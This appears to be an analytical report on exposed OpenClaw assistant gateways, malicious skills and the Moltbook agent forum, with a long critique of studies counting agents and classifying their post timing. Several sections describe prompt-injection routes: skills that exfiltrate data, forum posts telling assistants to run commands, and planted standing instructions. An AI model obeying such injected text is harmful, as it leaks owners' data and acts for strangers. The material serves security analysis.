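In an ordinary installation, the gateway accepts connections only from the computer it runs on. An owner can change a setting to allow connections from the local network or from a private network of her own devices. A home router normally still keeps outsiders away, but on a rented server with a public address, the wider setting lets anyone on the internet reach the gateway's control page.

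The code review found that OpenClaw listens on all networks by default when installed through Docker, a common way of packaging software, but not in an ordinary installation. TechRadar's *OpenClaw has yet another major security flaw* also describes the gateway as local by default. Techzine repeated SecurityScorecard's more general claim that OpenClaw listens on all networks automatically.

Cruz thinks convenience explains most of the exposure. People wanted to reach their assistant from anywhere, so they rented a cheap server, as many online influencers recommended, and changed settings until the error messages stopped.

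A visitor who finds the control page still has to log in, but two weaknesses undermined the login. The gateway trusted connections from its own machine, and some owners placed a forwarding program in front of it. Xakep's *ИИ-агент или угроза?* (2026) explains that when this program was badly configured, all traffic from the internet looked local. The gateway also accepted any password, even a single letter.

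### What the scans counted

Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security firm Dvuln, was among the first to warn about exposed gateways. He saw hundreds on the internet and examined some by hand. *Deploying Moltbot (Formerly Clawdbot)* (2026) quotes his result from The Register: of those he examined, eight had no login and gave full access to run commands, while the rest had varying protection. Xakep reports that he examined several dozen.

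Larger scans followed. Modat's *Moltbot Unmasked* and Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild* counted control pages. Bitsight scanned the whole internet once a day on the gateway's usual port, the numbered channel on which a program accepts connections. SecurityScorecard's *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface* describes a search for the project's icons and for telltale certificates and domain names. The Decoder's *OpenClaw (formerly Clawdbot) and Moltbook let attackers walk through the front door* reports a simpler scan by an X user. *ASTELD* and CyberDesserts' *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (2026) give very different figures for late March.

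| Date in 2026 | Who counted | Method | Gateways found | Without a login |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By 27 January | O'Reilly | Examined some by hand | Hundreds seen | Eight of those examined |
| Late January | X user, in The Decoder | Open ports | 954 | "Many" |
| 26–28 January | Modat | Control pages | 635 | Not given |
| 31 January | Censys | Titles of control pages | 21,639 | Not given; most asked for a token |
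| 27 January–8 February | Bitsight | Usual port, daily | Over 30,000 in all | Not given |
| 9 February | SecurityScorecard | Icons, certificates, domain names | 40,214 | Not given |
| Late March | Unnamed, in *ASTELD* | "Live checks" | Over 500,000 | Not given |
| 31 March | Censys, in CyberDesserts | Software fingerprint | 63,070 | Not given |

The last column, which matters most for who could direct an assistant, is nearly empty. A scanner can detect a control page, but someone has to try the page to learn whether it lets strangers in, and Cruz writes that his team left other people's installations alone. Even so, *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) reports more than 900 gateways without authentication, where The Decoder wrote only "many" of 954. Both probably draw on the same scan.

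### What the counts miss and what they count twice

SecurityScorecard found 40,214 gateways at 28,663 internet addresses, about 1.4 per address. Some servers may run several assistants, but the scan could also count one assistant twice if it answers on two ports or under two domain names. Bitsight's total includes every gateway seen on at least one of thirteen days, so an owner who deleted the program from one server and reinstalled it on another would probably be counted twice. Modat's results included a decoy machine set up to attract attackers.

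Scans miss assistants for other reasons too. Bitsight's daily scan checked only one port, so it missed owners who had chosen another. Censys searched in January for pages titled with the program's two older names, a day after the program was renamed OpenClaw. None of the counts include owners who connect through a private network or an encrypted tunnel, or those who kept the local default. Scans therefore miss most ordinary assistants on home computers, and exposure counts are a poor guide to how many assistants exist.

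Trends in these counts are even less reliable. *More than 135,000 OpenClaw instances exposed to internet in latest vibe-coded disaster*, a copy of The Register's February article, takes its number from SecurityScorecard's live count, which was more than three times the figure in the report released that week. SecurityScorecard attributes the growth to adoption, but such a large jump in so short a time suggests that the counting method also changed. CyberDesserts compares that 135,000 with Censys's 63,070 and reports a fall of 53% in six weeks. Owners may well have closed their gateways after the warnings, but the two figures come from different firms and differ in method as well as date. *ASTELD*'s figure for about the same time is eight times Censys's.

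### Skills written by strangers

An assistant can also let an outsider in by installing a skill, because skills run with the assistant's access. A skill's writer declares the permissions it needs, but Ge found nothing that checks whether the skill stays within them.

On 28 January, Cisco's security researchers published a test of one third-party skill that sent data to an outsider and injected instructions into the assistant without the user noticing. O'Reilly tested the skill directory, now called ClawHub, where download counters were supposed to help people judge which skills to trust. According to Tech Jacks Solutions, he uploaded a skill that looked harmless, pushed its counter past 4,000, and within eight hours had reached 16 developers in seven countries.

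Real attackers were doing the same. Fortune (2026) reported on 3 February that researchers had found 14 fake skills, uploaded within days, that posed as cryptocurrency tools and infected computers. SANS Internet Storm Center lists a report by the firm Koi on 341 malicious skills. CyberDesserts cites a finding by the security company Snyk that 36% of all available skills carried a risk of prompt injection, the hiding of instructions in text that a model will read. Snyk's figure doesn't conflict with Koi's, because skills that carry a risk are a broader category than malicious ones.

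Owners who joined Moltbook in those weeks had already let their assistants install one skill from a stranger's server, so they had little reason to be more careful with the next one.

### Fixes, and what version 2.0 left alone

Steinberger answered early critics by listing existing safeguards, including, according to It's FOSS, the sandbox, lists of allowed commands and a built-in security audit. All of these depend on the owner knowing about them. Changes to the program helped more. The first release under the name OpenClaw removed the option of running without a login, and the code review found that the gateway will not start if an owner opens it to a network without a password or token. O'Reilly joined the project to help with security, according to The Register's *OpenClaw ecosystem still suffering severe security issues*.

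The programmers also repaired individual faults quickly. In February the firm Oasis found that a malicious website could guess the password of a gateway on the visitor's own computer, even one that accepted only local connections. TechRadar reports that the programmers fixed this within 24 hours. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (2026) counts 470 security advisories between 31 January and 15 April, in waves of 73, 150 and 247. More people were looking for faults each month, so the rise doesn't show that the program was getting worse. The gateway was one of the two largest sources of faults.

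In SecurityScorecard's scan, 78% of the gateways probably lacked the January fixes, because their control pages still showed one of OpenClaw's two earlier names. Cruz also saw new installations under the name Moltbot after it had been dropped, and could not explain them.

Version 2.0 left the most important default unchanged. The Register's review of 31 August found that the sandbox still doesn't switch on automatically and that passwords and API keys are stored unencrypted, so anyone who can read the disk can copy the keys. If the assistant's Moltbook key is among them, a thief could keep posting from another computer after the owner closed the gateway, until somebody reset the key. The review also noted that shared sessions have no file or network boundary, so people who share an assistant may reach more through it than the owner intended.

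### Restrictions in China

On 11 March 2026 the Chinese authorities stopped state-run enterprises and government agencies from installing OpenClaw on office devices. CyberDesserts reports that bank employees had to declare existing installations for a security review, and that the rules extended to personal phones connected to company networks. The authorities were worried about leaks, unauthorised deletion of data and energy use. At the time, some local governments were subsidising companies that built on OpenClaw.

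Three weeks later, about half of the gateways Censys counted were on Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu servers. These machines belonged mostly to developers and start-ups, so this doesn't mean that officials ignored the rules. An owner at home could still send an assistant to Moltbook.

### How far this affects forum posts

Simon Willison's phrase "lethal trifecta" describes an agent that has access to private data, reads untrusted text and can send messages out. An assistant with a mailbox already has all three. Moltbook adds a lot more untrusted text and a public place to post, so if a post persuaded Tarn to list its owner's suppliers, Tarn would publish the list in the comments.

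In February, a researcher at the security company Tenable (2026) posted on Moltbook asking assistants for simple information about their computers and giving them a command to run. He had "minimal success" but did obtain some information. This is weak evidence that assistants resist, because Tenable couldn't tell which accounts were assistants, and many may never have seen the posts. In the ZeroLeaks test reported by The Decoder, 91% of injection attempts succeeded when OpenClaw ran on Gemini 3 Pro. That model scored 2 out of 100 for security and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 39, so an owner's choice of model matters a good deal. Both models have since been superseded, and attacking an assistant directly is easier than attacking it through a post it has to notice in a feed.

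The evidence on exposed gateways is weaker. Attackers were looking for them, and Cruz quotes a team whose decoy gateway received its first probes within minutes. SecurityScorecard matched 549 gateways with earlier breaches, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances*, but a match does not show that anyone gave the assistant an order. None of the scans checked whether an exposed assistant had a Moltbook account, and none traced a post to an intruder. Moltbook's database leak, which is also the source of the forum's count of human owners, gave outsiders a more direct way to post as somebody else's agent.

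So it seems unlikely that intruders wrote more than a small part of what appeared on the forum, but the possibility is harder to dismiss for a single strange post. If a stranger reached Tarn's gateway and typed "recommend this coin on Moltbook", the message would arrive in the same place as Ines's messages, and the post would look like the result of an owner nudge. If he added a line to HEARTBEAT.md instead, it would work as a standing instruction until she noticed it. Ines could check the logs, but Ge found that OpenClaw keeps them in a folder where a compromised assistant can overwrite or delete them.

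## Platform counts: how many assistants joined and how many returned

Moltbook's records are a better guide to how many assistants joined than scans for exposed gateways, because most of the records are public and several research teams have copied them through the API. Published counts range from a few hundred to nearly three million, mainly because "joined" can mean registering an account, claiming it, posting or commenting with it, or still doing so weeks later.

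### Registered accounts

Moltbook claimed 1.5 million registered agents within days of opening. The security firm Wiz examined the forum's unprotected database in early February and put the number of human owners at about 17,000. The site did not limit how fast accounts could register. Weidener and colleagues mention a researcher who demonstrated that a single agent could create hundreds of thousands of them. If those accounts stayed in the database, that test accounts for a good part of the 1.5 million.

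The speed of sign-ups also suggests scripts. Weidener and colleagues date the 1.5 million accounts to the first 72 hours, which would be nearly six new accounts a second. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, gives just over 150,000 for the same period. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the counter jumped by more than a million in a very short time, which scripts could do far more easily than owners pasting a line into a chat, who probably could not do it at all.

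| Date in 2026 | Registered accounts | With a verified owner | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early February | 1.5 million | About 17,000 owners | 1.1%, if each had one agent |
| 3 March | 2,852,409 | Not given | |
| 6 June | 2,895,874 | 206,839 | 7.1% |
| 1 October | 2.92 million | 214,000 | 7.3% |

Apart from Wiz's count of owners, these are Moltbook's own figures, and Exame recorded the October ones. The counter rose by an average of about 84,000 accounts a day up to 3 March, about 460 a day from then until June, and about 200 a day over the summer. By early March it had reached 98% of its October value. Growth may have slowed because the operators had begun to limit sign-ups, or because the people running the scripts had lost interest. The counter probably includes every account ever registered, so it doesn't show how many owners have since uninstalled their assistants.

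### How many agents each owner has

Dividing 1.5 million agents by 17,000 owners gives 88 each, and Li takes this to mean that 17,000 people operated all the agents. *MoltGraph* (Mukherjee, Akcora and Kantarcioglu, 2026) found far fewer agents per owner in data collected between 28 January and 26 February. Its 11,874 agents belong to 9,019 X accounts, nearly all of which have one agent each. The X account of Moltbook's founder, Matt Schlicht, has 2,328 agents. Only five other owners have more than one, and none of them has more than four.

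Both sets of figures can be right, because they cover different accounts. Wiz's totals included every account in the database, whether or not it had ever posted. Mukherjee and colleagues found their agents by following the forum's public feeds, so they would seldom have found an account that a script had registered and left alone. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* (2026) describes the link to a person as optional. If 17,000 owners had one agent each and a few scripts had registered another 1,483,000 accounts that nobody claimed, the average would still be 88 agents per owner.

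Other data support this explanation. *Behind the Prompt* (2026), which covers about half the posts from the first 12 days, includes 46,872 agents, and every profile lists an owner. Zerhoudi and colleagues found a nearly one-to-one match between agents and X accounts in a much larger set of profiles. So the typical agent that posted had an owner with no other agents, at least under the same X account.

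One person can still control several X accounts. Li describes agents with numbered names, such as MoltBot_1 and MoltBot_2, which suggest one operator registered them together. Li also argues that a single operator ran four accounts that wrote 131,399 comments, 32.4% of the total, nearly all on 5 February. The main evidence is that these accounts often commented on the same post within seconds of each other.

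### The founder's 2,328 agents

Mukherjee and colleagues say that Schlicht created many agents to maintain and test the site. This is probably true of some of them, such as ClawdClawderberg, which seems to have written all five posts on the announcements board. But the 2,328 agents attributed to him make up a fifth of the dataset and include all ten of the agents whose posts drew the most discussion. One of these, eudaemon_0, called skill.md "an unsigned binary" in a post, which is an odd complaint from the founder of the site that publishes it. Another, XiaoZhuang, asked in Chinese how other agents cope with losing their memory.

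It seems unlikely that Schlicht, the forum's owner, ran all these agents. If he had, he would be responsible for much of its best-known content. The larger dataset by Zerhoudi and colleagues has 108,490 profiles and 106,916 X accounts. If every X account has at least one of those profiles, only 1,574 profiles are left over, so no single owner could have more than 1,575 agents.

A fault in the data is a better explanation. When an agent's profile gave no owner, the collection software may have picked up the founder's name from elsewhere on the page, or Moltbook may have used his account as a placeholder. The dataset also lists Schlicht with no followers on X, so its owner details are clearly incomplete. The same fault should have affected the agents with no X account on record, about 520 by subtraction, so this explanation has a gap too. Still, it is safer to treat most of the 2,328 as agents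 with unknown owners.

### Accounts that posted

By either of two counts, only about one registered account in twenty had done anything visible by early March. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) combined ten public datasets and counted 148,335 agents between 27 January and 28 February. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 120,811 accounts that had posted in a period nine days longer. Their total is probably lower because a single collection effort misses some accounts, though the combined data could also contain duplicates.

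Feng and colleagues have an owner's X account on record for only 35.3% of their agents, while *Behind the Prompt* has one for every agent. The difference is probably due to their ten datasets, some of which may not have included profiles, so 35.3% is best read as a minimum.

Most accounts that posted did so only a few times. *Behind the Prompt* found that in the first 12 days, 39% of agents posted at most once, 41% posted two to five times, and only 7% posted more than 20 times. An assistant that joined on the first day and followed the four-hour routine would have had about 60 chances to post in that period, excluding the 44 hours the site was offline after the database leak. However, many joined later, and the routine did not require a post at each visit.

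Commenting was even more concentrated. Feng and colleagues report an average of 137.8 comments per agent, but their 3,156,286 comments spread across all 148,335 agents average only 21. The reported average must leave out agents that never commented, which implies that roughly 22,900 agents wrote all the comments. The true number may be higher, since 39% of the comments in Li's data have no author name.

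Some active accounts may not have taken part in any discussion. In the combined dataset, 57.2% of posts contain a fixed line of code for trading mbc-20, a token that exists only on Moltbook. An account that published only such lines still counts as an agent that posted.

### Accounts that kept posting

*Let There Be Claws* (2026) and *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (2026) both measure persistence as the time between an account's first and last action, and the second paper's data cover a longer period. Cha and Kim (2026), in *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community*, instead looked at who posted during 15 days in spring, about six weeks after Meta bought the forum.

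| Source | Period in 2026 | Accounts followed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Let There Be Claws* | Early weeks | 15,082 | Half lasted under 2.5 minutes; 23.6% lasted a day and 13.1% three days |
| Li | 14 days to 10 February | 629 early accounts that posted at regular intervals | 474 (75.4%) posted nothing in the later part |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | 27 January–9 March | 53,809 with at least five actions | 49,891 (92.7%) were silent for the last two days |
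| Cha and Kim | 19 April–3 May | 3,479 authors of posts | 13.1%, about 456, were active on all 15 days |
| *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* | Launch to at least three months later | All users | Tens of thousands lasted under two weeks, hundreds three months or more |

All five results suggest that many assistants stopped returning, but the early figures exaggerate how many. *Let There Be Claws* gives an account that acted only once a lifespan of zero, even if its assistant kept visiting. Accounts that joined shortly before the data ends could only have short recorded lifespans, which must explain much of the drop in average lifespan from 85 hours for the earliest arrivals to 0.7 hours for the latest.

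Zerhoudi and colleagues also use a strict test, which an assistant that posted once every three days would fail about a third of the time. Even with a generous allowance for occasional posters, most of the 53,809 would still count as gone. Zerhoudi and colleagues compare their 92.7% with Reddit communities, which keep about 50–60% of new users beyond the first week, but the two measures differ.

Li's 629 accounts are the most surprising, because a timer had probably been driving them, so lost interest wouldn't explain why they stopped. Li suggests that many were experiments that their owners abandoned. The later part of the data covers only several days, so a few may have come back afterwards. Of the 55,932 agents in the full 14 days, 37,130 first posted after the initial period, so the forum looked busy even though most of its early regulars had left.

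The outage is another possible explanation. When Moltbook returned on 3 February, it had reset every agent's key, and owners had to reconnect their assistants by hand. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' data, the largest group of lost accounts was last active around 1 and 2 February. They attribute this to a burst of sign-ups that didn't last, but many of those assistants may have had keys that no longer worked. In Tarn's case, the gateway would have kept waking it, but Moltbook's server would have refused every post until Ines reconnected it. She would have learned of the problem only if Tarn reported it.

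Assistants that don't post may also still be visiting. An assistant can fetch the feed at every heartbeat, find nothing worth commenting on and leave no public trace. The March rule against needless posts encouraged such silent visits, and it took effect about a week before Zerhoudi and colleagues stopped collecting data. Moltbook's operators could count these visits from the server's logs, but they don't seem to have published a count, so the number of assistants that still visit is unknown.

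The accounts that remained in spring were unusually busy. Cha and Kim counted 202,213 posts in 15 days, about 13,500 a day, compared with about 33,000 a day in the forum's first six weeks. The number of authors fell much more than the posting rate, although a 15-day period would include fewer authors than a 40-day one anyway. The busiest tenth, some 350 accounts, wrote 78.1% of the posts, about 30 a day each. The most active account posted every 3.4 minutes. OpenClaw's default heartbeat can't produce that rate with one post per visit, so the persistent accounts don't fairly represent ordinary owners' assistants.

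### Which software and models the accounts run

People often describe Moltbook as a forum for OpenClaw assistants, and OpenClaw is probably the most common software there, but nobody seems to have measured its share. *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook*, despite its title, notes that the agents come from various frameworks. Mukherjee and colleagues list model information as a possible addition to later versions of their dataset. Some accounts have "OpenClaw" in their names, but that doesn't prove they run on it.

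Moltbook may not be able to tell assistants from people and scripts, because all three send its server the same commands. The posts would not show which model wrote them either, because OpenClaw works with models from Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and xAI, and with models that run on the owner's computer.

The share also depends on whether one counts accounts or activity. The busiest persistent account that Zerhoudi and colleagues found made 58,995 posts and comments, typically about a hundredth of a second apart. A language model takes much longer than that to write a comment, so the account was almost certainly a script sending text in batches. OpenClaw assistants could therefore be most of the accounts that ever posted but have written less than half of the comments. An average over all of Moltbook's posts or comments may reflect a few scripts more than the assistants that ordinary owners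 sent there.

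## Post timing: telling scheduled posts from prompted ones

Every Moltbook post has a public timestamp, so an outsider can study when an account posts without seeing its owner's files or messages. If OpenClaw's timer starts every turn, posts should come at fairly even intervals, but if an owner prompts her assistant whenever she thinks of it, the intervals will be uneven. In February 2026 Li, of Tsinghua University, used this difference to separate accounts that post on a schedule from those that people prompt.

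### Li's measure

For each account with at least five posts, Li measured the gaps between posts and dropped any gap under a second as a duplicate submission. The coefficient of variation (CoV) is then

CoV = standard deviation of the gaps ÷ mean of the gaps

The standard deviation measures how far the gaps between posts typically lie from their mean. Dividing it by the mean gives the coefficient of variation (CoV), which allows comparison between accounts that post hourly and accounts that post daily. An account with gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours has a CoV of 0.18. One with gaps of 1, 1, 2 and 12 hours has the same average gap but a CoV of 1.16.

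Li left out comments because agents often comment in reaction to something that has just appeared, and because the four accounts that flooded the forum with comments would have distorted the results. The classes change a good deal between the paper's two versions.

| CoV | Li's label | Accounts, 12 February version | Share | Share, 7 February version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.3 | Very regular | 584 | 5.9% | 16.2% |
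| 0.3–0.5 | Regular | 926 | 9.4% | 10.4% |
| 0.5–1.0 | Mixed | 2,941 | 29.9% | 36.7% |
| 1.0–2.0 | Irregular | 3,722 | 37.8% | 27.0% |
| Above 2.0 | Very irregular | 1,665 | 16.9% | 9.8% |

Li calls accounts below 0.5 autonomous and accounts above 1.0 human-influenced. By these cutoffs, 15.3% of the 9,838 accounts in the later version were autonomous, 54.8% were human-influenced and 29.9% were unclear. The other 46,094 accounts, 82.4% of the total, had too few posts to classify. Accounts labeled autonomous thus make up 2.7% of all accounts that posted, and those labeled human-influenced make up 9.6%.

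Li's earlier version covered ten days and 7,807 accounts with three or more posts. In that version, 26.5% of accounts had a CoV below 0.5 and 36.8% had one above 1.0. Li attributes the change to the later version's longer period and its exclusion of comments. Its higher minimum number of posts probably mattered too. An account with three posts has only two gaps between posts, a and b, and the simplest formula gives it a CoV of |a − b| ÷ (a + b), which is never more than 1. The other common formula multiplies this by 1.41. An account with three posts could therefore rarely or never count as human-influenced in the earlier version, even if a person wrote all of them.

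Regular accounts posted a median of 11.3 times a day, against 5.0 for irregular ones, which Li takes as evidence of heartbeats. But 11.3 posts a day is about one every two hours, and until about 5 February Moltbook told agents to visit only every four hours. Many of the regular accounts were probably following some other schedule, such as a cron job or a script. Li also assumes that only agents running on OpenClaw can post, although anyone with an account key can. If an account never had a heartbeat, irregular posting doesn't show that somebody interrupted one.

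### The shutdown as a natural experiment

Li had no list of accounts known to be scheduled or prompted to check the labels against. Li instead used Moltbook's shutdown after its database leak as a natural experiment, meaning an event that nobody arranged for research but that should affect the two groups differently. After the agents' keys were reset, owners had to reconnect their assistants by hand. Li reasoned that people who were actively prompting their agents would notice first, and the data seemed to support this. Of the authors who posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall.

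Elsewhere in the same paper, Li explains the restart the opposite way. Li also computed the share of regular accounts over short windows:

- 30 January to 2 February: 9.2%
- 3 to 6 February: 47.9%
- 7 to 10 February: 39.3%

Li explains the jump by saying that heartbeat-driven agents "required no manual reconfiguration" and were posting again before the people who prompt their agents came back. This conflicts with Li's own description of the reset as affecting every agent. The percentages can both be right, since one covers six hours and the other four days. But the explanations contradict each other, because scheduled agents cannot have been slower to return because they needed their owners and also faster because they didn't.

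The outage also distorts the CoV. An agent that posts exactly every four hours for two days before the outage and two days after it has 22 gaps of four hours and one of 44, which gives a CoV of 1.42. Li would call it human-influenced although a timer started every post. Any agent that posted every four hours and was active before and after the outage would score above 1.0 in Li's fourteen days. Li's list of steps for processing the gaps doesn't include removing the outage.

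If Li did leave the outage in the data, the natural experiment is very weak evidence. Many of the accounts that came back within six hours must have posted before the shutdown, so their records contain the long gap, whereas accounts that never returned, or that joined later, don't have it. Early returners would then look irregular whether or not anyone had prompted them. This would also help explain why 39 to 48% of accounts are regular in the two windows after the restart but only 15.3% are over the whole period.

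The 36.9% is also out of date. It comes from the 7 February version, where the irregular share was about that size. The later version repeats it with the same test statistic, even though the irregular share in that version is 54.8%. The 87.7% is still high compared with 54.8%, but the difference is 33 points rather than 51.

Li's dates for the outage don't match its reported length of 44 hours. From 17:35 on 31 January to 13:25 on 3 February is almost 68 hours. A start on 1 February would give 44, but Li's own data include comments from 2 February. Another dataset, in *Fast Response or Silence* (2026), has a gap of 41.7 hours, so the reported length is probably about right and the error is in the dates.

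Li acknowledges writing the paper in less than three weeks, with a lot of help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain. Such slips are understandable, but they affect the evidence Li relies on most.

### What Li concludes about the famous posts

Li applied the labels to the first account to post on each of six themes that had made Moltbook famous. Three themes (consciousness, cryptocurrency and Crustafarianism, a joke religion about crustaceans) began with accounts with values above 1.0. Hostility to humans began with an account at 0.881. Li could not classify the accounts that first wrote about secret languages or used the phrase "my human". So none of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous account, and Li concludes that people had probably staged the most alarming posts.

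Chance would often produce the same result. If 15.3% of accounts are autonomous, four classifiable accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones 51% of the time (0.847⁴). A CoV also describes an account's habits over days or weeks, so it cannot show whether somebody prompted a particular post.

Li also argues that these themes faded after the restart. Posts hostile to humans fell from 0.43% of all posts to 0.06%, and posts about consciousness fell from 10.2% to 4.0%. Li reasons that such content needed people to keep it going and disappeared when they had to reconnect. But in an earlier version of the paper, whose data end on 5 February, posts hostile to humans had fallen only to 0.14%, and adding five more days of data brought the figure down to 0.06%. If slow reconnection had caused the drop, the share should have recovered as people came back. Fading novelty, or a surge of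 other posts that lowered every theme's share, explains a continuing decline better.

### Content and owners

The two versions also differ on whether other evidence supports the timing labels. On 7 February Li reported that it did. The owner's X account had no followers, a possible sign of a throwaway account, for 18.3% of very regular accounts and 28.5% of very irregular ones. Posts by very irregular accounts also scored about twice as high for promotion and other signs of human direction. Li argued that labels capturing only random variation would have no systematic relationship with content or owners.

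Five days later, with more data, the relationship had disappeared. On a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association), Li puts the link between timing and content at 0.04, and the link between timing and owners is just as weak. Neither is statistically significant. By the earlier version's standard, the labels had failed a test, but Li now describes the signals as measuring different dimensions of human involvement and calls their independence informative.

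The failure may be partly due to the content measure, because the later version used simple keyword matching, which could have missed a weak relationship. Li also points out that an owner can have an agent post advertisements at regular intervals, so promotion and irregular timing need not go together. But that makes "autonomous" a misleading name for regular accounts, since they may be carrying out an owner's advertising plan.

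### Automatic agents with uneven gaps

Suppose an assistant wakes at a fixed interval T and posts with probability p at each visit, regardless of what it did before. The number of visits from one post to the next, N, then follows the geometric distribution:

P(N = k) = (1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹ p, with mean 1/p and standard deviation √(1 − p)/p

Each gap is N × T. The interval T appears in both the standard deviation and the mean, so it cancels:

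CoV = √(1 − p)

An assistant that posts at every visit has a CoV of 0, and one that posts at three visits in four has a CoV of √0.25, or 0.5. An assistant that posts on fewer than 75% of its visits therefore exceeds Li's limit for autonomous accounts, even if no person prompted its posts. Most assistants probably post less often than that, because posting was optional in Moltbook's routine for checking the feed.

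Skipping visits can't raise the long-run CoV above 1, however rarely the assistant posts. The formula therefore explains how an automatic account could end up in the mixed class, but not why more than half of Li's accounts exceeded 1.0. Ordinary interruptions can raise the CoV above 1. The accounts in this table are invented, and a program starts all their posts.

| Posting pattern | CoV | Li's label |
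|---|---|---|
| The same advertisement every hour, from a person's script | 0 | Very regular |
| A visit every four hours, with a post at half of them | 0.71 | Mixed |
| A post every four hours for three days, then every hour for five days | 0.73 | Mixed |
| Posts at hours 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, on a laptop that then sleeps until the next day | 1.17 | Irregular |
| A post every hour from 9:00 to 21:00, because the owner has set active hours | 1.59 | Irregular |
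| Ten posts two seconds apart, then an hour's pause, repeated | 2.98 | Very irregular |

The laptop's gaps are 2, 2, 2, 2 and 16 hours. Their mean is 4.8 hours and their standard deviation is 5.6, which gives a coefficient of variation of 1.17. Nobody prompted the assistant, but its owner caused the 16-hour gap by closing the lid every evening, which is a kind of human influence, though not the kind Li means.

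During Li's fourteen-day study period, Moltbook's operators shortened the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes. An assistant that followed the new instruction could look less regular than one that ignored it. Studies that cover longer periods will include more such changes. Li found that extending the period from ten to fourteen days lowered the autonomous share by 4.7 percentage points, before counting new accounts, because some accounts that had looked regular no longer did. Li infers that the longer period revealed irregularity that was already there. Closed laptops, changed settings and exhausted credit would also lower the share.

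The method can also mistake prompted accounts for autonomous ones. An account with exactly five posts has only four gaps. If a person prompts an assistant at completely random moments, those four gaps will still give a CoV below 0.5 in 13 to 20% of cases, depending on the formula used for the standard deviation. This is about the same as the 15.3% that Li found autonomous. With ten posts the figure drops to 3% at most, so how much this matters depends on how many of the 9,838 accounts had barely enough posts.

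Checking whether the gaps between posts are multiples of one interval could reveal a timer more reliably than the CoV, which depends only on the spread of the gaps. An assistant that wakes every four hours and sometimes skips a post has gaps of about 4, 8 or 12 hours, and hardly any of 5 or 7. This pattern holds however many posts it skips.

### Lewis's objection

The philosopher Holly Lewis (2026), in *Autoreflection*, accepts half of Li's inference. A person is unlikely to post on the exact hour or half hour, day and night, for a week, so regular timing is good evidence of automation. Irregular timing is weaker evidence: "Regularity can be dispositive; irregularity, only evidential." An agent may act outside its schedule because somebody mentioned it, another program triggered it, or it is retrying after a server limit. It may miss a visit because a laptop shut down or its owner ran out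 of tokens, and it may also visit without posting.

The calculations above support Lewis. Li's paper, published months earlier, only partly answers the objection. Li recognised that technical faults and different personas could make an automatic account post irregularly, and tried to rule this out by checking the labels against content, owners and the shutdown. Content and owners showed no relationship with timing, and the result of the shutdown check may just reflect the 44-hour gap. Li also suggests that researchers test the method on agents whose prompting they know.

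Regular timing shows that a program chose when to post, which is weaker evidence than "dispositive" suggests. Li argues that even intervals are hard to fake because keeping them up over dozens of posts takes sustained effort, but a single cron job can do it without that effort. Li concedes elsewhere that a careful operator could schedule prompts. The account in the table that posts an hourly advertisement is as regular as an account can be, but no assistant runs it.

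Lewis instead treats gaps too short for a person to type in as a sign of automation, using a public dataset of 290,251 posts and 1.8 million comments with timestamps precise to a fraction of a second. Li removed this evidence by leaving out comments and dropping gaps under a second. An account that Li classes as irregular can therefore count as automatic by Lewis's test.

One of Li's famous posts seems to be such a case. Li traces the consciousness theme to a post of 28 January about error correction in several fields, and finds it consistent with "careful human composition". Lewis mentions a post on that subject by an agent called Dominus, very probably the same post. On the same night, Dominus published a 601-character comment 0.43 seconds after its previous one, faster than anyone could have typed it. This shows that software sent the comments, but not that Dominus wrote about consciousness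 without being told to, and Lewis makes no such claim about the post's timing. A person could also write comments in advance and have a script send them. Ruling this out requires quick, specific replies to comments that had only just appeared. Lewis makes this argument for the agent void_watcher, which answered three comments, all about three minutes old, within 1.1 seconds.

### Other timing studies

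Zerhoudi and colleagues also calculated the CoV for the 100 most active accounts that were still posting or commenting at the end of their data. Ninety-nine had a CoV of 0.7 or above, which they classed as irregular, and they concluded that the accounts were automatic. Li would probably have called many of them human-influenced. The two studies aren't directly comparable, because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted comments and kept the shortest gaps, and 26.1% of their 545,833 gaps lasted less than a second. But bursts can give a high CoV even under Li's rules, as the ten quick posts in the table show.

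They also tested whether the accounts acted at random moments, each at a steady average rate, and decisively rejected this. But the test pooled the gaps from all 100 accounts, and a mixture of fast and slow accounts would fail it even if each acted at random. The gaps under a second are therefore better evidence of automation than the test result.

Zerhoudi and colleagues found that posts that received comments got their first one after a median of 55 seconds, which they attribute to programs that watch the forum constantly. Ordinary heartbeats could produce a similar delay. More than 15,000 agents were active on a busy day in early February. If each visited every four hours on its own schedule, about one would arrive every second, so a new post would have about 55 visitors in its first 55 seconds.

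Replies to comments are harder to explain by heartbeat schedules. *Fast Response or Silence* followed 223,316 comments and estimated that 9.8% got a reply within an hour, nearly all of them within five minutes. Half of the replies came in under five seconds. If assistants had answered at their next heartbeat, the delays would have been spread over half an hour or several hours. The replies therefore seem to come mostly from scripts or from agents already in the middle of a visit, and rarely from assistants returning on a timer.

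*Fast Response or Silence* also tested for Moltbook's four-hour cycle. Using the longest unbroken stretch of data, it measured whether activity clustered at a particular point within four-hour blocks. Weidener and colleagues report that it found no reliable four-hour pattern. This is weak evidence against timers, because each assistant's cycle starts when its owner sets it up. If the test combined the activity of all agents, thousands of assistants posting exactly on schedule would together show no pattern.

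*Let There Be Claws* reports that the 20 most active accounts it studied were all unevenly active across the 24 hours, and several did nearly everything within two to six hours of the day. A person's waking hours could produce this pattern, as could a laptop that is on only in the evening or a script that ran once. The accounts were also active at quite different hours from one another, so they shared no daily rhythm.

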